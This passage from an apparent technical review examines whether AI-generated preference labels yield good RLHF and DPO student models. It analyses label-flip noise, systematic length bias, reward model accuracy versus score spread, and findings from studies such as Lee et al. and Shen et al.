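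Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, later compared labellers on the same Reddit summaries, using DPO. Win rates over the SFT model were 60.2% with human labels, 59.2% with GPT-4o labels and 56.4% with labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy against human preferences was 5.6 points lower than GPT-4o's. This time the order matches what the argument from transfer predicts, but the gaps are again small. On dialogue, GPT-4o's accuracy was 74.7%, only about 4 points below its accuracy on summaries, but the model trained on its labels won 49.2% of comparisons with the SFT model, against 55.7% for the model trained on human labels. So a fairly high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a gain, either. Xu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of people to judge the comparisons, so all of these win rates are weaker evidence about human judgment than Lee and colleagues'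 results.

### A small change in the labels and a clear change in the student

The experiment on prompts suggests the opposite. Lee and colleagues kept PaLM 2 Large as the labeller and trained two students on labels from different prompts. The plain prompt only asked which summary was better. The detailed one, which was the standard prompt, also defined a good summary and asked for an explanation. Labels from the plain prompt agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time, and labels from the detailed prompt agreed 78.0% of the time. When people compared the two students, they preferred the one trained on the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, which is significantly different from an even split. After correcting for length, the figure is 55%.

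This is fairly good evidence that labels affect the students trained on them. The pairs, the labeller and the training procedure were the same, so the prompt is the obvious explanation for the difference. Lee and colleagues cautiously suggest that small gains in agreement may noticeably improve the final student, but add that two students are too few to generalise from.

It is much weaker evidence that agreement with people made the difference. The reward models came out in the opposite order, with the one trained on plain-prompt labels matching people on 77.9% of held-out pairs and the one trained on detailed-prompt labels on 74.2%. If agreement explained the result, we would expect the detailed-prompt reward model to match people more often too, though how well such accuracies predict a student's quality is a larger question. The detailed prompt may have changed something that an agreement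 rate doesn't measure. For example, it may have changed the labels' confidence, or made the labeller favour summaries that cover more of the post, which evaluators then liked.

Comparing the two experiments also shows that the labels' agreement rates can't be inferred from the students' scores. A 15-point difference in agreement between the large and small labellers went with a 3-point gap in win rate over the baseline, while a 2-point difference between the prompts went with a 4-point gap.

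### Comparisons through a common baseline

People compared the students directly with each other in the experiment on prompts, but in the experiment on large and small labellers they compared each student only with the SFT baseline, which is a weaker test.

Medical statisticians face this problem when two drugs have each been tested against a placebo but not against each other. Thorlund and Mills (2012), in *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis*, explain that the variance of the indirect estimate of the difference between the drugs is the sum of the variances of the two placebo comparisons. If a fixed number of patients is split evenly between those comparisons, each has twice the variance of a single trial with all the patients, and adding the two variances doubles it again. An indirect comparison therefore needs 4,000 patients to match the precision of a direct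 trial with 1,000.

Comparing two students by their win rates against a baseline loses information. If both students' summaries of a post beat the baseline's, or both lose to it, the results don't show which student's was better. Suppose the students win 71% and 68% of the time, independently of each other. They then both win on 48% of posts and both lose on 9%, so more than half of the posts don't help to separate them. A very strong or very weak baseline makes this worse. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues had model judges compare 22 systems with a common opponent. When the opponent was o3, the strongest of them, it beat every other system on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't help to rank the others. They advise against using a common opponent to compare three systems or fewer.

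The size of the gap can suffer as well as its precision. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, the win rates of students A and B over a baseline imply a win rate for A over B:

P(A beats B) = σ(logit p_A − logit p_B), where logit p = log[p / (1 − p)]

For the two prompts, win rates of 67% and 63% imply that the detailed-prompt student should beat the plain-prompt one 54% of the time. In fact it won 59%. The same calculation is possible for the other pairs of students on summaries:

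| Students compared | Win rates over baseline | Implied direct win rate | Observed | Implied, length-corrected | Observed, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed vs plain prompt | 67%, 63% | 54% | 59% | 54% | 55% |
| Small labeller: direct scoring vs reward model | 74%, 68% | 57% | 60% | 56% | 56% |
| Machine-made vs human labels | 71%, 73% | 48% | 50% | 48% | 47% |
| Large vs small labeller | 71%, 68% | 54% | not run | 50% | not run |

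Before the length correction, the direct comparisons show larger differences than the baseline implies in the two cases where the students clearly differed. After the correction, the implied and observed figures are within a point of each other, so length may explain much of the mismatch.

Model judges have a similar inconsistency. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes preferred system A to B, B to C and C to A. This happened on 4% of instructions when the three systems clearly differed in quality and on 8% when they were close. The ranking of systems by win rate also changed with the baseline.

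Detecting a 59% direct win rate at two standard errors takes about 120 ratings. Detecting the gap between win rates of 67% and 63% takes about 1,140 ratings for each student, or nearly 2,300 in all, if the ratings are independent. Lee and colleagues' evaluators often ranked several students' summaries of the same post together, which somewhat reduces the number needed.

The table therefore lacks the comparison that matters most for the argument from transfer, a direct one between the large labeller's student and the small labeller's. It might well have shown a preference that the baseline comparisons were too coarse to detect, but on the length-corrected figures it might equally have shown none.

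### Simulated walkers

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, asked the same question about students that produce movement instead of text. Each student had to learn to make a simulated two-legged figure stand, walk or run. The artificial labeller was a hand-written reward function for the task, not a language model. Given two clips of the figure moving, it marked the one that earned more reward as preferred.

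In the first round of labelling, the figure had not yet learned any task, so the same 200 pairs of clips could serve for all three. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority vote became the human label. After dropping 27 pairs that people could not judge, Metcalf and colleagues counted how often the human and artificial labels matched. They trained students on each set of labels for 20,000 steps, with ten random seeds, and expressed the results as a fraction of what a student trained on the true reward function achieved:

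| Task | Labels that match | Student's score, human labels | Student's score, artificial labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Stand | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Walk | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

The students performed most alike on running, the task where the labels matched least. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that two sets of labels don't need to match closely for their students to perform similarly. The running result is enough to support this, because one counterexample disproves any rule that similar students must have had similar labels.

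Three tasks are too few to establish the stronger claim that the table seems to support, that less matching goes with a smaller gap. Three gaps can fall in six orders, and two of those line up perfectly with the matching rates, one in each direction, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in three. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Running takes longest to learn even with the true reward function, which may leave less room for a gap early in training. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the running score changed with the labels in another experiment. Students trained on the pairs that people agreed about most scored 1.08, and those trained on the pairs they agreed about least scored 0.87.

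People often declared a tie and the reward function never produced one, so every human tie counts as a mismatch. A matching rate of 0.58 therefore means that the two labellers picked opposite clips less than 42% of the time.

Metcalf and colleagues scored the students with the reward function that had generated the artificial labels, rather than by human judgment. This should have favoured the students trained on the artificial labels, but in this first round the human-labelled students still scored higher on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties helped, because early on neither clip looks much like walking or running, and a forced choice between them trains the student on a preference that means little.

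The advantage reversed as training went on. Over the full 500,000 steps, with nine more rounds of labels, the students trained on artificial labels did better on every task. After the last round they scored 0.96 for standing, compared with 0.61 for those trained on human labels. By then each student was producing its own clips for labelling, so the two groups were no longer learning from the same pairs.

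## Why a student can do well on labels that are often wrong

The argument from transfer rests on the assumption that labels that disagree with people would have produced a worse student. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the small labeller agreed with people 15 points less often than the large one, yet its student's win rate was only 3 points lower. A student can apparently learn well even when many of its labels are wrong. Part of the reason is that mistakes average out over many labels, and when the mistakes follow no pattern, we can calculate how many of them averaging can offset.

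### Random flips shrink a preference but keep its direction

Suppose that a share p of people prefer Summary 2 of the girlfriend pair. A labeller copies the choice of one person picked at random, but with probability e it records the opposite choice. The probability q of a label for Summary 2 then has the same form as the win rate from a judge that makes random mistakes:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

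and its distance from an even split is

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

When e is 0.3, the labeller agrees with the person it copies 70% of the time. If 80% of people prefer Summary 2, then 62% of labels favour it. The majority is smaller but still favours the same summary, and this holds for every pair as long as e is below one half. At one half, the labels split evenly on every pair and carry no information. Above one half, the majorities reverse.

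A reward model trained on the flipped labels learns smaller differences in score. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, a preference of 80% corresponds to a score difference of 1.39, and one of 62% to only 0.49. Reinforcement learning then trades off the reward r against a drift penalty with weight β. Only the ratio of r to β matters for this trade-off, so shrinking the rewards has about the same effect as raising β. The student moves in the right direction but not as far, and a developer can make up much of the shortfall by lowering β.

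Random flips mainly increase the number of labels needed to detect a preference. Flipping multiplies the distance between q and one half by 1 − 2e, but a single label remains about as variable as before if the preference was weak to begin with. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the preference takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. For example, it takes about 400 unflipped labels to show, at two standard errors, that people prefer a summary 55% of the time and not 50%. With e at 0.3, it takes about 2,500.

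| Flip rate e | Agreement rate | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1× |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 80% | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 70% | 6.3× |
| 0.4 | 60% | 25× |
| 0.45 | 55% | 100× |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels. The multiplier is larger for strong preferences (about 16 for a 90% preference at e = 0.3), but those preferences need few labels anyway.

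A reward model averages over different pairs of summaries that share a feature, such as one summary inventing a detail and the other not, rather than over 2,500 labels of a single pair. If the labeling mistakes are unrelated to that feature, six times as many pairs will give about the same ranking of answers.

### The same agreement rate with errors that favour length

Now take a second labeller that also agrees with people 70% of the time, but whose mistakes all favour the longer summary. Suppose that the summary people prefer is the longer one in half of the pairs. This labeller never errs on those, so all its mistakes fall in the other half:

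| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | Random errors: labels that match people | Length errors: labels that match people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better summary is longer | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Better summary is shorter | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| All pairs | 100% | 70% | 70% |

Given enough data, a reward model that can detect both quality and length will learn from the first set to score the better summary higher in every pair, so it will agree with people far more often than its labels did. From the second set, it will learn to score the longer summary higher in every pair, because most labels favour the longer summary even where people prefer the shorter one. It will then agree with people half the time, which is no better than chance, and collecting six times as many labels would only make it more confident in its scores.

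So the overall flip rate matters less than the flip rate within each kind of pair that the student can tell apart. If the second labeller made its length error on fewer than half of the pairs where the shorter summary is better, most labels would be right for both kinds of pair. In this example, that corresponds to an overall agreement rate above 75%. Even then, the labels would still reward length to some extent, which people's judgments did not.

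### Reward models trained on flipped labels

To test the effect of random flips, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers at random in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance held up until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels.

In their detailed figures, reward models trained with 30% of labels flipped kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90%. These percentages make the results look better than they are, because a reward model that guesses is right half the time. If the best accuracy were 70% (an invented figure), keeping 95% of it would mean an accuracy of 66.5%, and keeping 79% would mean about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.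 The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

The changes in the reward models fit the derivation well. As the flip rate rose, the probabilities they gave to the better answer moved toward 0.5 but for most pairs did not cross it. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so this shift barely affected it. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the flips even improved calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The average calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

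Preference datasets also contain more labels than training a reward model requires. On a benchmark of varied tasks, Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 examples were often enough, and that adding more sometimes made the results worse. By the rule above, 100,000 labels with 30% flipped carry about as much information as 16,000 unflipped ones. That is still more than 10,000, so a developer could barely notice the loss.

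Training on ordinary human labels already relies on this surplus. Shen and colleagues cite a 73% agreement rate between annotators on general instructions. If each annotator starts from a shared opinion and departs from it at random, that rate implies that each departs from it on about 16% of pairs. RLHF works despite this noise, so it is unsurprising that it can also work with an imperfect machine labeller.

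The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether the errors of Lee and colleagues' small labeller were random. Its agreement rate was 62.7%, against 78.0% for the large labeller. If its errors were random, each of its labels would be worth about a fifth of one from the large labeller, which is equivalent to halving the dataset a little more than twice. Shen and colleagues quote an estimate by Stiennon and colleagues that doubling the summary dataset adds about 1.1% to a reward model's accuracy, so random errors should have lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. The actual gap between the two reward models was 7.8 points, which suggests that many of the small labeller's errors were systematic. The calculation is crude, because Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs where the human labeller was confident, and because smaller datasets may gain more from each doubling.

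### DPO on coin flips and reversed labels

A reward model's accuracy doesn't directly measure the quality of a student's answers. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) tested how reversed labels affect the answers of a trained student. They started with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, as their SFT baseline and trained it with DPO on a dataset that had both human preferences and preferences from GPT-4-Turbo. They then repeated the training with a growing share of the labels reversed. GPT-4 scored the students' answers to the MT-Bench questions from 1 to 10, and the SFT baseline scored 6.75.

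| Labels flipped | Student's score, GPT-4-Turbo labels | Student's score, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.99 | 6.72 |
| 5% | 6.96 | 6.76 |
| 25% | 7.01 | 6.73 |
| 50% | 7.08 | 6.70 |
| 75% | 6.98 | 6.58 |

In the last two rows, half and three quarters of the labels are flipped. Flipping half makes each label effectively a coin toss. Labels like these, which carry no preference, are called *sham labels*, and the student trained on them had the highest score in the table. With three quarters flipped, 1 − 2e is −0.5, so the labels carry as much information as they do at 25%, but they favor the answers that GPT-4-Turbo rejected. The student trained on them still scored 0.23 above the baseline.

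Averaging can't explain these scores, because it predicts that a student will learn only when fewer than half the labels are flipped. At half, the student would learn nothing, and above half it would get worse. If we take the scores at face value, the students trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels must have gained from something other than which answer each label favoured. Studies of mathematics training have found a similar effect, in which random rewards raised scores.

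But the differences between these scores may be due to chance. Across flip rates, the scores span only 0.13 points with GPT-4-Turbo's labels and 0.18 with human labels, and each score is an average over only 160 answers. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 (an assumption, since Devanathan and colleagues don't report it), each average has a standard error of about 0.16. Even the 0.24-point gain from unflipped labels would then be hard to distinguish from chance. The score of the student trained on unflipped GPT-4-Turbo labels also rose by 0.18 points in the last quarter of its training.

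The student trained on unflipped human labels scored slightly below the baseline, so there was no gain for flipping to remove. The low score seems to have been partly due to the settings. When Devanathan and colleagues tuned β, the score with unflipped human labels rose from 6.72 to 7.18, a bigger change than any amount of flipping caused. They didn't repeat the DPO flip experiment at every flip rate with a tuned β, and they used only one starting model and one dataset.

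MT-Bench can at least detect a bad student, so the flat results for ordinary DPO aren't simply due to the benchmark giving every model about a 7. Devanathan and colleagues also tried conservative DPO, a variant that allows for some wrong labels by training toward less certain preferences. With the same GPT-4-Turbo labels, its score fell from 6.99 with no labels flipped to 6.31 with 25% flipped and 5.46 with 75% flipped.

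The study's human check addresses a different question. Devanathan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4, as the judge, might favour students trained on labels from a closely related model. They had three annotators compare the student trained on unflipped GPT-4-Turbo labels with the one trained on unflipped human labels, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the student trained on GPT-4-Turbo labels won 63 of the 160 comparisons and the other won 46, with 51 ties.

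The annotators' preferences agree in direction with GPT-4's scores but don't establish a difference. Without ties, their judgments split 63 to 46, and 109 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in eight (sign test, p ≈ 0.13). The true p-value is probably higher, because the 160 answers come in pairs from 80 two-turn conversations and are not independent. More importantly, no person compared a student trained on flipped labels with one trained on clean labels, so the only evidence that flips made no difference is GPT-4's scores.

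### Noise that does harm

Other experiments have found that wrong labels do clear damage. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to continue the openings of film reviews so that the reviews were positive. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure the outcome exactly. The classifier labelled 10,000 training pairs and scored the finished students. Students trained on clean labels averaged a reward of 0.99 out of 1. When 40% of the labels were flipped, the average was 0.88 for DPO and 0.78 for reinforcement learning with a reward model.

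The standard deviations, 0.32 and 0.41, are almost exactly what rewards of only 0 and 1 would give at those averages. So the students probably wrote clearly positive reviews most of the time and clearly negative ones in about 12% and 22% of cases, rather than writing slightly less positive reviews throughout.

The information needed to do better was still in the labels. Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected version of DPO uses the flip rate e to adjust the training loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

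corrected loss = [(1 − e) · loss(label as given) − e · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the random flips, this corrected loss equals the loss on the clean labels. The student trained with it on the same flipped data averaged 0.99, the same as if no labels had been flipped. The correction needs a good estimate of the flip rate and assumes that the flips are random. Still, two students trained on identical labels scored 0.88 and 0.99, so a student's score depends on the training method as well as the labels.

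Smaller amounts of random noise can also reduce performance substantially. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't use the baseline as a reference. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model as the judge and corrects for length, the SFT baseline had a win rate of 17.1% and the student trained on clean labels had one of 32.1%. With 20% of labels flipped, the student's win rate was 25.1%, so it lost nearly half of its gain over the baseline.

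Random noise can therefore be harmful. But the student still beat its baseline by 8 points, so this comparison alone would have given no reason to suspect the labels.

Cho and colleagues also ran something close to the comparison between random and length errors described above. They trained a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. In one set of runs they flipped labels at random. In the other they chose which labels to flip by the length of the replies, so that the flips favoured shorter ones. They then measured how often the student's implied reward was higher for the reply that people preferred, on held-out pairs:

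| Labels flipped | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, flips that favour shorter replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by one point when the flips were random and by nearly twelve when they depended on length. This is the clearest evidence here that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because accuracy with length-based flips was higher at 20% than at 10%, which suggests a good deal of variation between runs. The drop at 10% is also larger than the simple example implies. One possible reason is that DPO's implied reward is a sum over the words of a reply, which may make length especially easy to learn.

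Dr.DPO, an existing method for resisting wrong preference labels, did better than plain DPO at every rate of random flips, but worse when labels were flipped according to length. With 40% of labels flipped by length, its accuracy was 44.9%, which is below chance.

### When the labeller is a weaker model

Artificial label flips are convenient to study, but a real labeller's mistakes usually have causes. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small language models as unreliable labellers for larger ones on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following (*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*). They point out that such labellers' errors tend to be systematic because they come from faulty reasoning or biases.

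In one set-up, a small model first wrote example answers for a larger model's supervised fine-tuning. A classifier built from the same small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and the larger model trained on those comparisons with DPO. The classifier had learned to tell correct reference answers from poor ones that the small model had written. Comparing two answers from a stronger model is a different and harder task.

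DPO on these comparisons improved the SFT model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. On the mathematics problems, DPO did improve the student when Ye and colleagues replaced the classifier with an oracle that always picked the better answer. So in this experiment bad labels did produce a worse student, as the argument from transfer requires.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the drift penalty. A small β worked best with the oracle's labels because it let the student move far from a flawed starting point. With the unreliable labels, a small β let the student learn the classifier's mistakes, and only a large β gave any gain. But a large β also kept the student close to the SFT model, which had picked up errors from the small model's examples. The classifier's mistakes needed a higher β, whereas random flips need a lower one to make up for shrunken rewards.

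However, Ye and colleagues raised performance in all four of their combinations of models and tasks by using the same kind of unreliable comparison differently. They used it to decide whether to replace an example answer with one written by the larger model, then retrained from scratch on the revised examples. This method needs only a labeller that picks the better answer more than half the time, the same condition under which random flips leave a majority intact.

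### Which errors a student inherits

Ye and colleagues got a more encouraging result in their first training stage, where the larger model learned only from the small model's answers yet outperformed it on every task. Burns and colleagues had described this effect in classification tasks in 2023 and called it *weak-to-strong generalization*. Ye and colleagues' larger model still did much worse than it would have if trained on correct examples, so it had copied some of the small model's errors and avoided others.

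Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors get through for a simple kind of student. The labels are numbers, such as quality scores, and the student fits them by least squares, using a fixed set of features of each answer. Geometrically, this projects the labels onto the patterns that the features can express, so the model is a *projection student*. Write δ for the labeller's error across all answers. One part of it, Pδ, is a pattern that the student's features can express, and the rest, Qδ, is not. With ‖·‖² for the average squared size,

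error of the labels = ‖Pδ‖² + ‖Qδ‖²

error of the student = A + ‖Pδ‖²

A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, because its features can't fully express the right scores. The student copies all of Pδ and none of Qδ, so it has a lower error than its labeller whenever the error it filters out, ‖Qδ‖², is larger than A.

Li and Cai give an example with two labellers whose average squared error is the same, 5, and a student for which A is 2:

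| | Error the student can express | Error it can't express | Error of the labels | Error of the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Second labeller | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The first student is more accurate than its labeller and the second is less accurate, even though the two labellers are equally accurate. More generally, when the label error is 5 and A is 2, the student's error could be anything from 2 to 7.

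Nearly any student can detect length, so an error that follows length belongs to Pδ, and the student learns it in full. An error that depends on some obscure detail of the text may belong to Qδ for a small student. Random flips differ slightly because they average out into the shrinkage derived earlier. The student inherits that shrinkage, which squared error counts as a mistake, but the order of the answers stays the same.

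The result also depends on what the student can learn. A student with richer features has a smaller A, but it can express more of its labeller's quirks. One that could express any pattern would reproduce the labeller exactly, including its errors. Lee and colleagues' students were versions of a small model, and the largest reward models in Shen and colleagues' tests had 7 billion parameters. A larger student trained on the same labels might reproduce errors that these models were too limited to learn.

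For students that aren't projections, wrong labels can be better than right ones. Li and Cai describe a student so heavily regularised that it learns half the value of any label. If the right score is 1, the student learns 0.5 from a correct label and 1 from a label of 2. Something similar could happen if a student were trained with a strong drift penalty on an overconfident labeller's preferences, since the exaggerated preferences would partly offset the penalty.

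The formulas hold for squared error and a student that is linear in its features. Preference training uses a different loss and usually adjusts the whole network, so the numbers don't apply to it directly. Li and Cai's experiments all use synthetic data. In one, the rank correlation between a labeller's accuracy and its usefulness to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real labellers behave like this.

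Under these formulas, a student's result gives only a minimum for the error in its labels. Suppose a researcher knows that A is 2 and measures the student's error as 3, so the student inherited an error of 1. The error of the labels is then at least 1, but it could be 5 or 50, because Qδ doesn't affect the student's result. A good downstream score is therefore evidence that the labels were free of large errors of the kind that this student could learn and this evaluation could detect. That is useful to know, but it is a much narrower claim than saying the labels agree with human judgment.

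Li and Cai construct two situations in which the labellers give the same labels and the students trained on those labels make the same predictions, but the right answers differ. The first labeller's student is less accurate than the labeller in one situation and more accurate in the other. Someone who saw only the labels and the students could not tell which situation they were in without at least some trusted human labels, and more unlabelled data would not help.

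## Whether more accurate labels make better students

In Lee and colleagues' experiment on prompts, people preferred the student whose reward model was less accurate. The argument from transfer depends on more accurate reward models usually producing the students people prefer. One pair of students can't show whether they usually do, but several studies have compared more reward models, from six to 113.

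Most of these studies measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs. This isn't quite the same as the agreement rate of the labels the model learned from, but the two measures are equivalent when the reward model is itself the labeller.

### Nine labellers and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine popular reward models as labellers. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Each reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred answer of a pair. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank, the same for every reward model. The researchers trained nine students on these pairs with DPO and measured human preference for them on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days.

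The best predictor of a student's rating was its reward model's accuracy on individual human votes from the same site, with a correlation of about 0.77. How well the reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots overall barely predicted the student's rating.

This is the most direct evidence that student quality rises with agreement, but it comes from only nine students. With so few, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Accuracy was also the best of many candidate metrics, and picking the best tends to inflate its correlation.

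The students didn't differ much, either. The best had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, so the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine rated slightly below the model they started from, which rated 1178. A reward model's size didn't predict its usefulness. The student of InternLM2-20B rated 1173, while the student of the smaller InternLM2-7B rated 1204.

### Choosing the best of several answers

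A reward model can also improve answers without being used to train another model. In *best-of-N sampling*, a fixed model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did this with 113 reward models, each choosing from 16 answers per question on seven benchmarks, mostly covering maths, coding, facts and following instructions. A reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 test, which mainly measures how often it finds the one good answer among four, had a correlation of 0.87 with the average benchmark result of the answers it chose.

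That figure is high partly because the two tasks are alike. Picking a good answer out of 16 is similar to picking one out of four, and no student has to learn anything between the two tasks. The reference labels also mostly reflect correctness, since Malik and colleagues avoided preferences as too subjective. The result therefore provides little evidence about agreement with people.

The link was much looser when Malik and colleagues trained students with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Across 17 reward models, those with low test scores tended to produce weaker students, but some of the top scorers produced poor students too. These failures occurred mainly when the reward model and the student had different lineages. The students started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and reward models built on a Llama Instruct model often didn't help them, even though the two models share a base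 model. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

Lineage doesn't explain the results on Chatbot Arena. One of the Skywork reward models was built on Llama 3.1 8B, like the student, yet the student it trained rated 1176, no better than without training. InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, did well. But if lineage matters for reinforcement learning, a student's score partly measures how well the student suits its labeller, not just how well the labels agree with people.

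### Students of equally accurate reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link in a setting where they could measure the truth exactly. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the "golden" reward, standing in for people, while the other nine served as imperfect copies. For each of the resulting 90 pairs, they optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against the copy and measured how much of the possible improvement in the golden reward's score Llama achieved.

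The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could still produce quite different students. For PPO, always choosing the most accurate reward model would have given about the same mean reciprocal rank as always choosing the one that produced the second-best student. The 90 pairs are not independent because they come from ten closely related models. The comparison also involved no people.

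There is a simple case in which accuracy would settle the matter. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Wen and colleagues use this assumption to work out how accuracy relates to over-optimisation. For best-of-N sampling, it implies that

share of the possible gain achieved = cos(π · (1 − accuracy))

where π is the number 3.14…, not the policy. An accuracy of 60% gives 31% of the gain, 70% gives 59%, 80% gives 81% and 90% gives 95%. Two equally accurate reward models would be equally useful.

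The results departed from the expected relationship even for best-of-N sampling. With one golden reward, the true score hardly fell however strongly the researchers selected for the copies' scores, but with another it eventually fell for nearly every copy. So the errors were not just independent noise, and their pattern mattered as well as their number, as it does with label errors that follow length.

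### Score spread

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. *Score spread* is the variance of those scores over the answers the student is likely to write. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a student learns slowly when score spread is low, however accurate the reward model is.

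In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. One training step changes the logit by

step size × probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

In an example with invented numbers, a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often and almost never writes D, which is nonsense. Two reward models rank the answers in the order A, B, C, D, and both use the full range from 0 to 1. The step size is 1.

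| Answer | Score, wide spread | Probability after one step | Score, narrow spread | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 37.9% | 1.00 | 33.8% |
| B | 0.60 | 33.1% | 0.96 | 33.3% |
| C | 0.20 | 29.0% | 0.92 | 32.9% |
| D | 0 | almost 0 | 0 | almost 0 |

Both reward models are perfectly accurate if A really is best and D worst, but the narrow one moves the student about a tenth as far, because most of its range of scores separates sensible answers from nonsense that the policy wouldn't write.

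More training doesn't necessarily close the gap, because the drift penalty limits how far the student moves from its starting point. With β at 0.2, the fully trained student would write A 87% of the time under the wide reward model and 40% under the narrow one. A developer could multiply the narrow scores by ten, but that would work only if the scores were compressed by the same factor on every prompt. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, rescale the scores separately for each prompt, which would remove the difference in this example.

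The general proof uses the same idea. If all the likely answers score about the same, no small change to the policy alters its average score much, so the gradient that drives training is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient can't grow quickly either, because the higher derivatives shrink along with it. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold cut in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The proof applies whether or not the scores are in the right order. Conversely, a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can train a policy quickly if it scores one good answer far above everything else.

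Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each of six reward models. They used another reward model in place of human judgment, both to check the six models' accuracy and to score the student. One of the six ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had compressed its scores into a narrow range. It improved the student more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the student's own answers correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the student's improvement correlated at 0.83 with the spread of a reward model's scores and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the student's own answers.

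The negative figure comes largely from the compressed reward model, which the researchers built to demonstrate a point, so it doesn't mean that accuracy hurts. Score spread and accuracy on the policy's answers rank the other five reward models in exactly the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues, because inaccurate reward models eventually steer the student in the wrong direction. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the one that had the widest spread raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. Which reward model worked best depended on the student.

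*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same update rule to show how some mistakes even help. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 5% of the time, a mediocre one 45% and a bad one 50%, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The average reward is 0.32, so the mediocre answer's logit grows by 0.45 × 0.28 = 0.126 and the excellent one's by only 0.05 × 0.68 = 0.034. The policy shifts toward the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer's logit grows. Shang and colleagues also designed accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do. These usually predicted students' results better, though sometimes still weakly.

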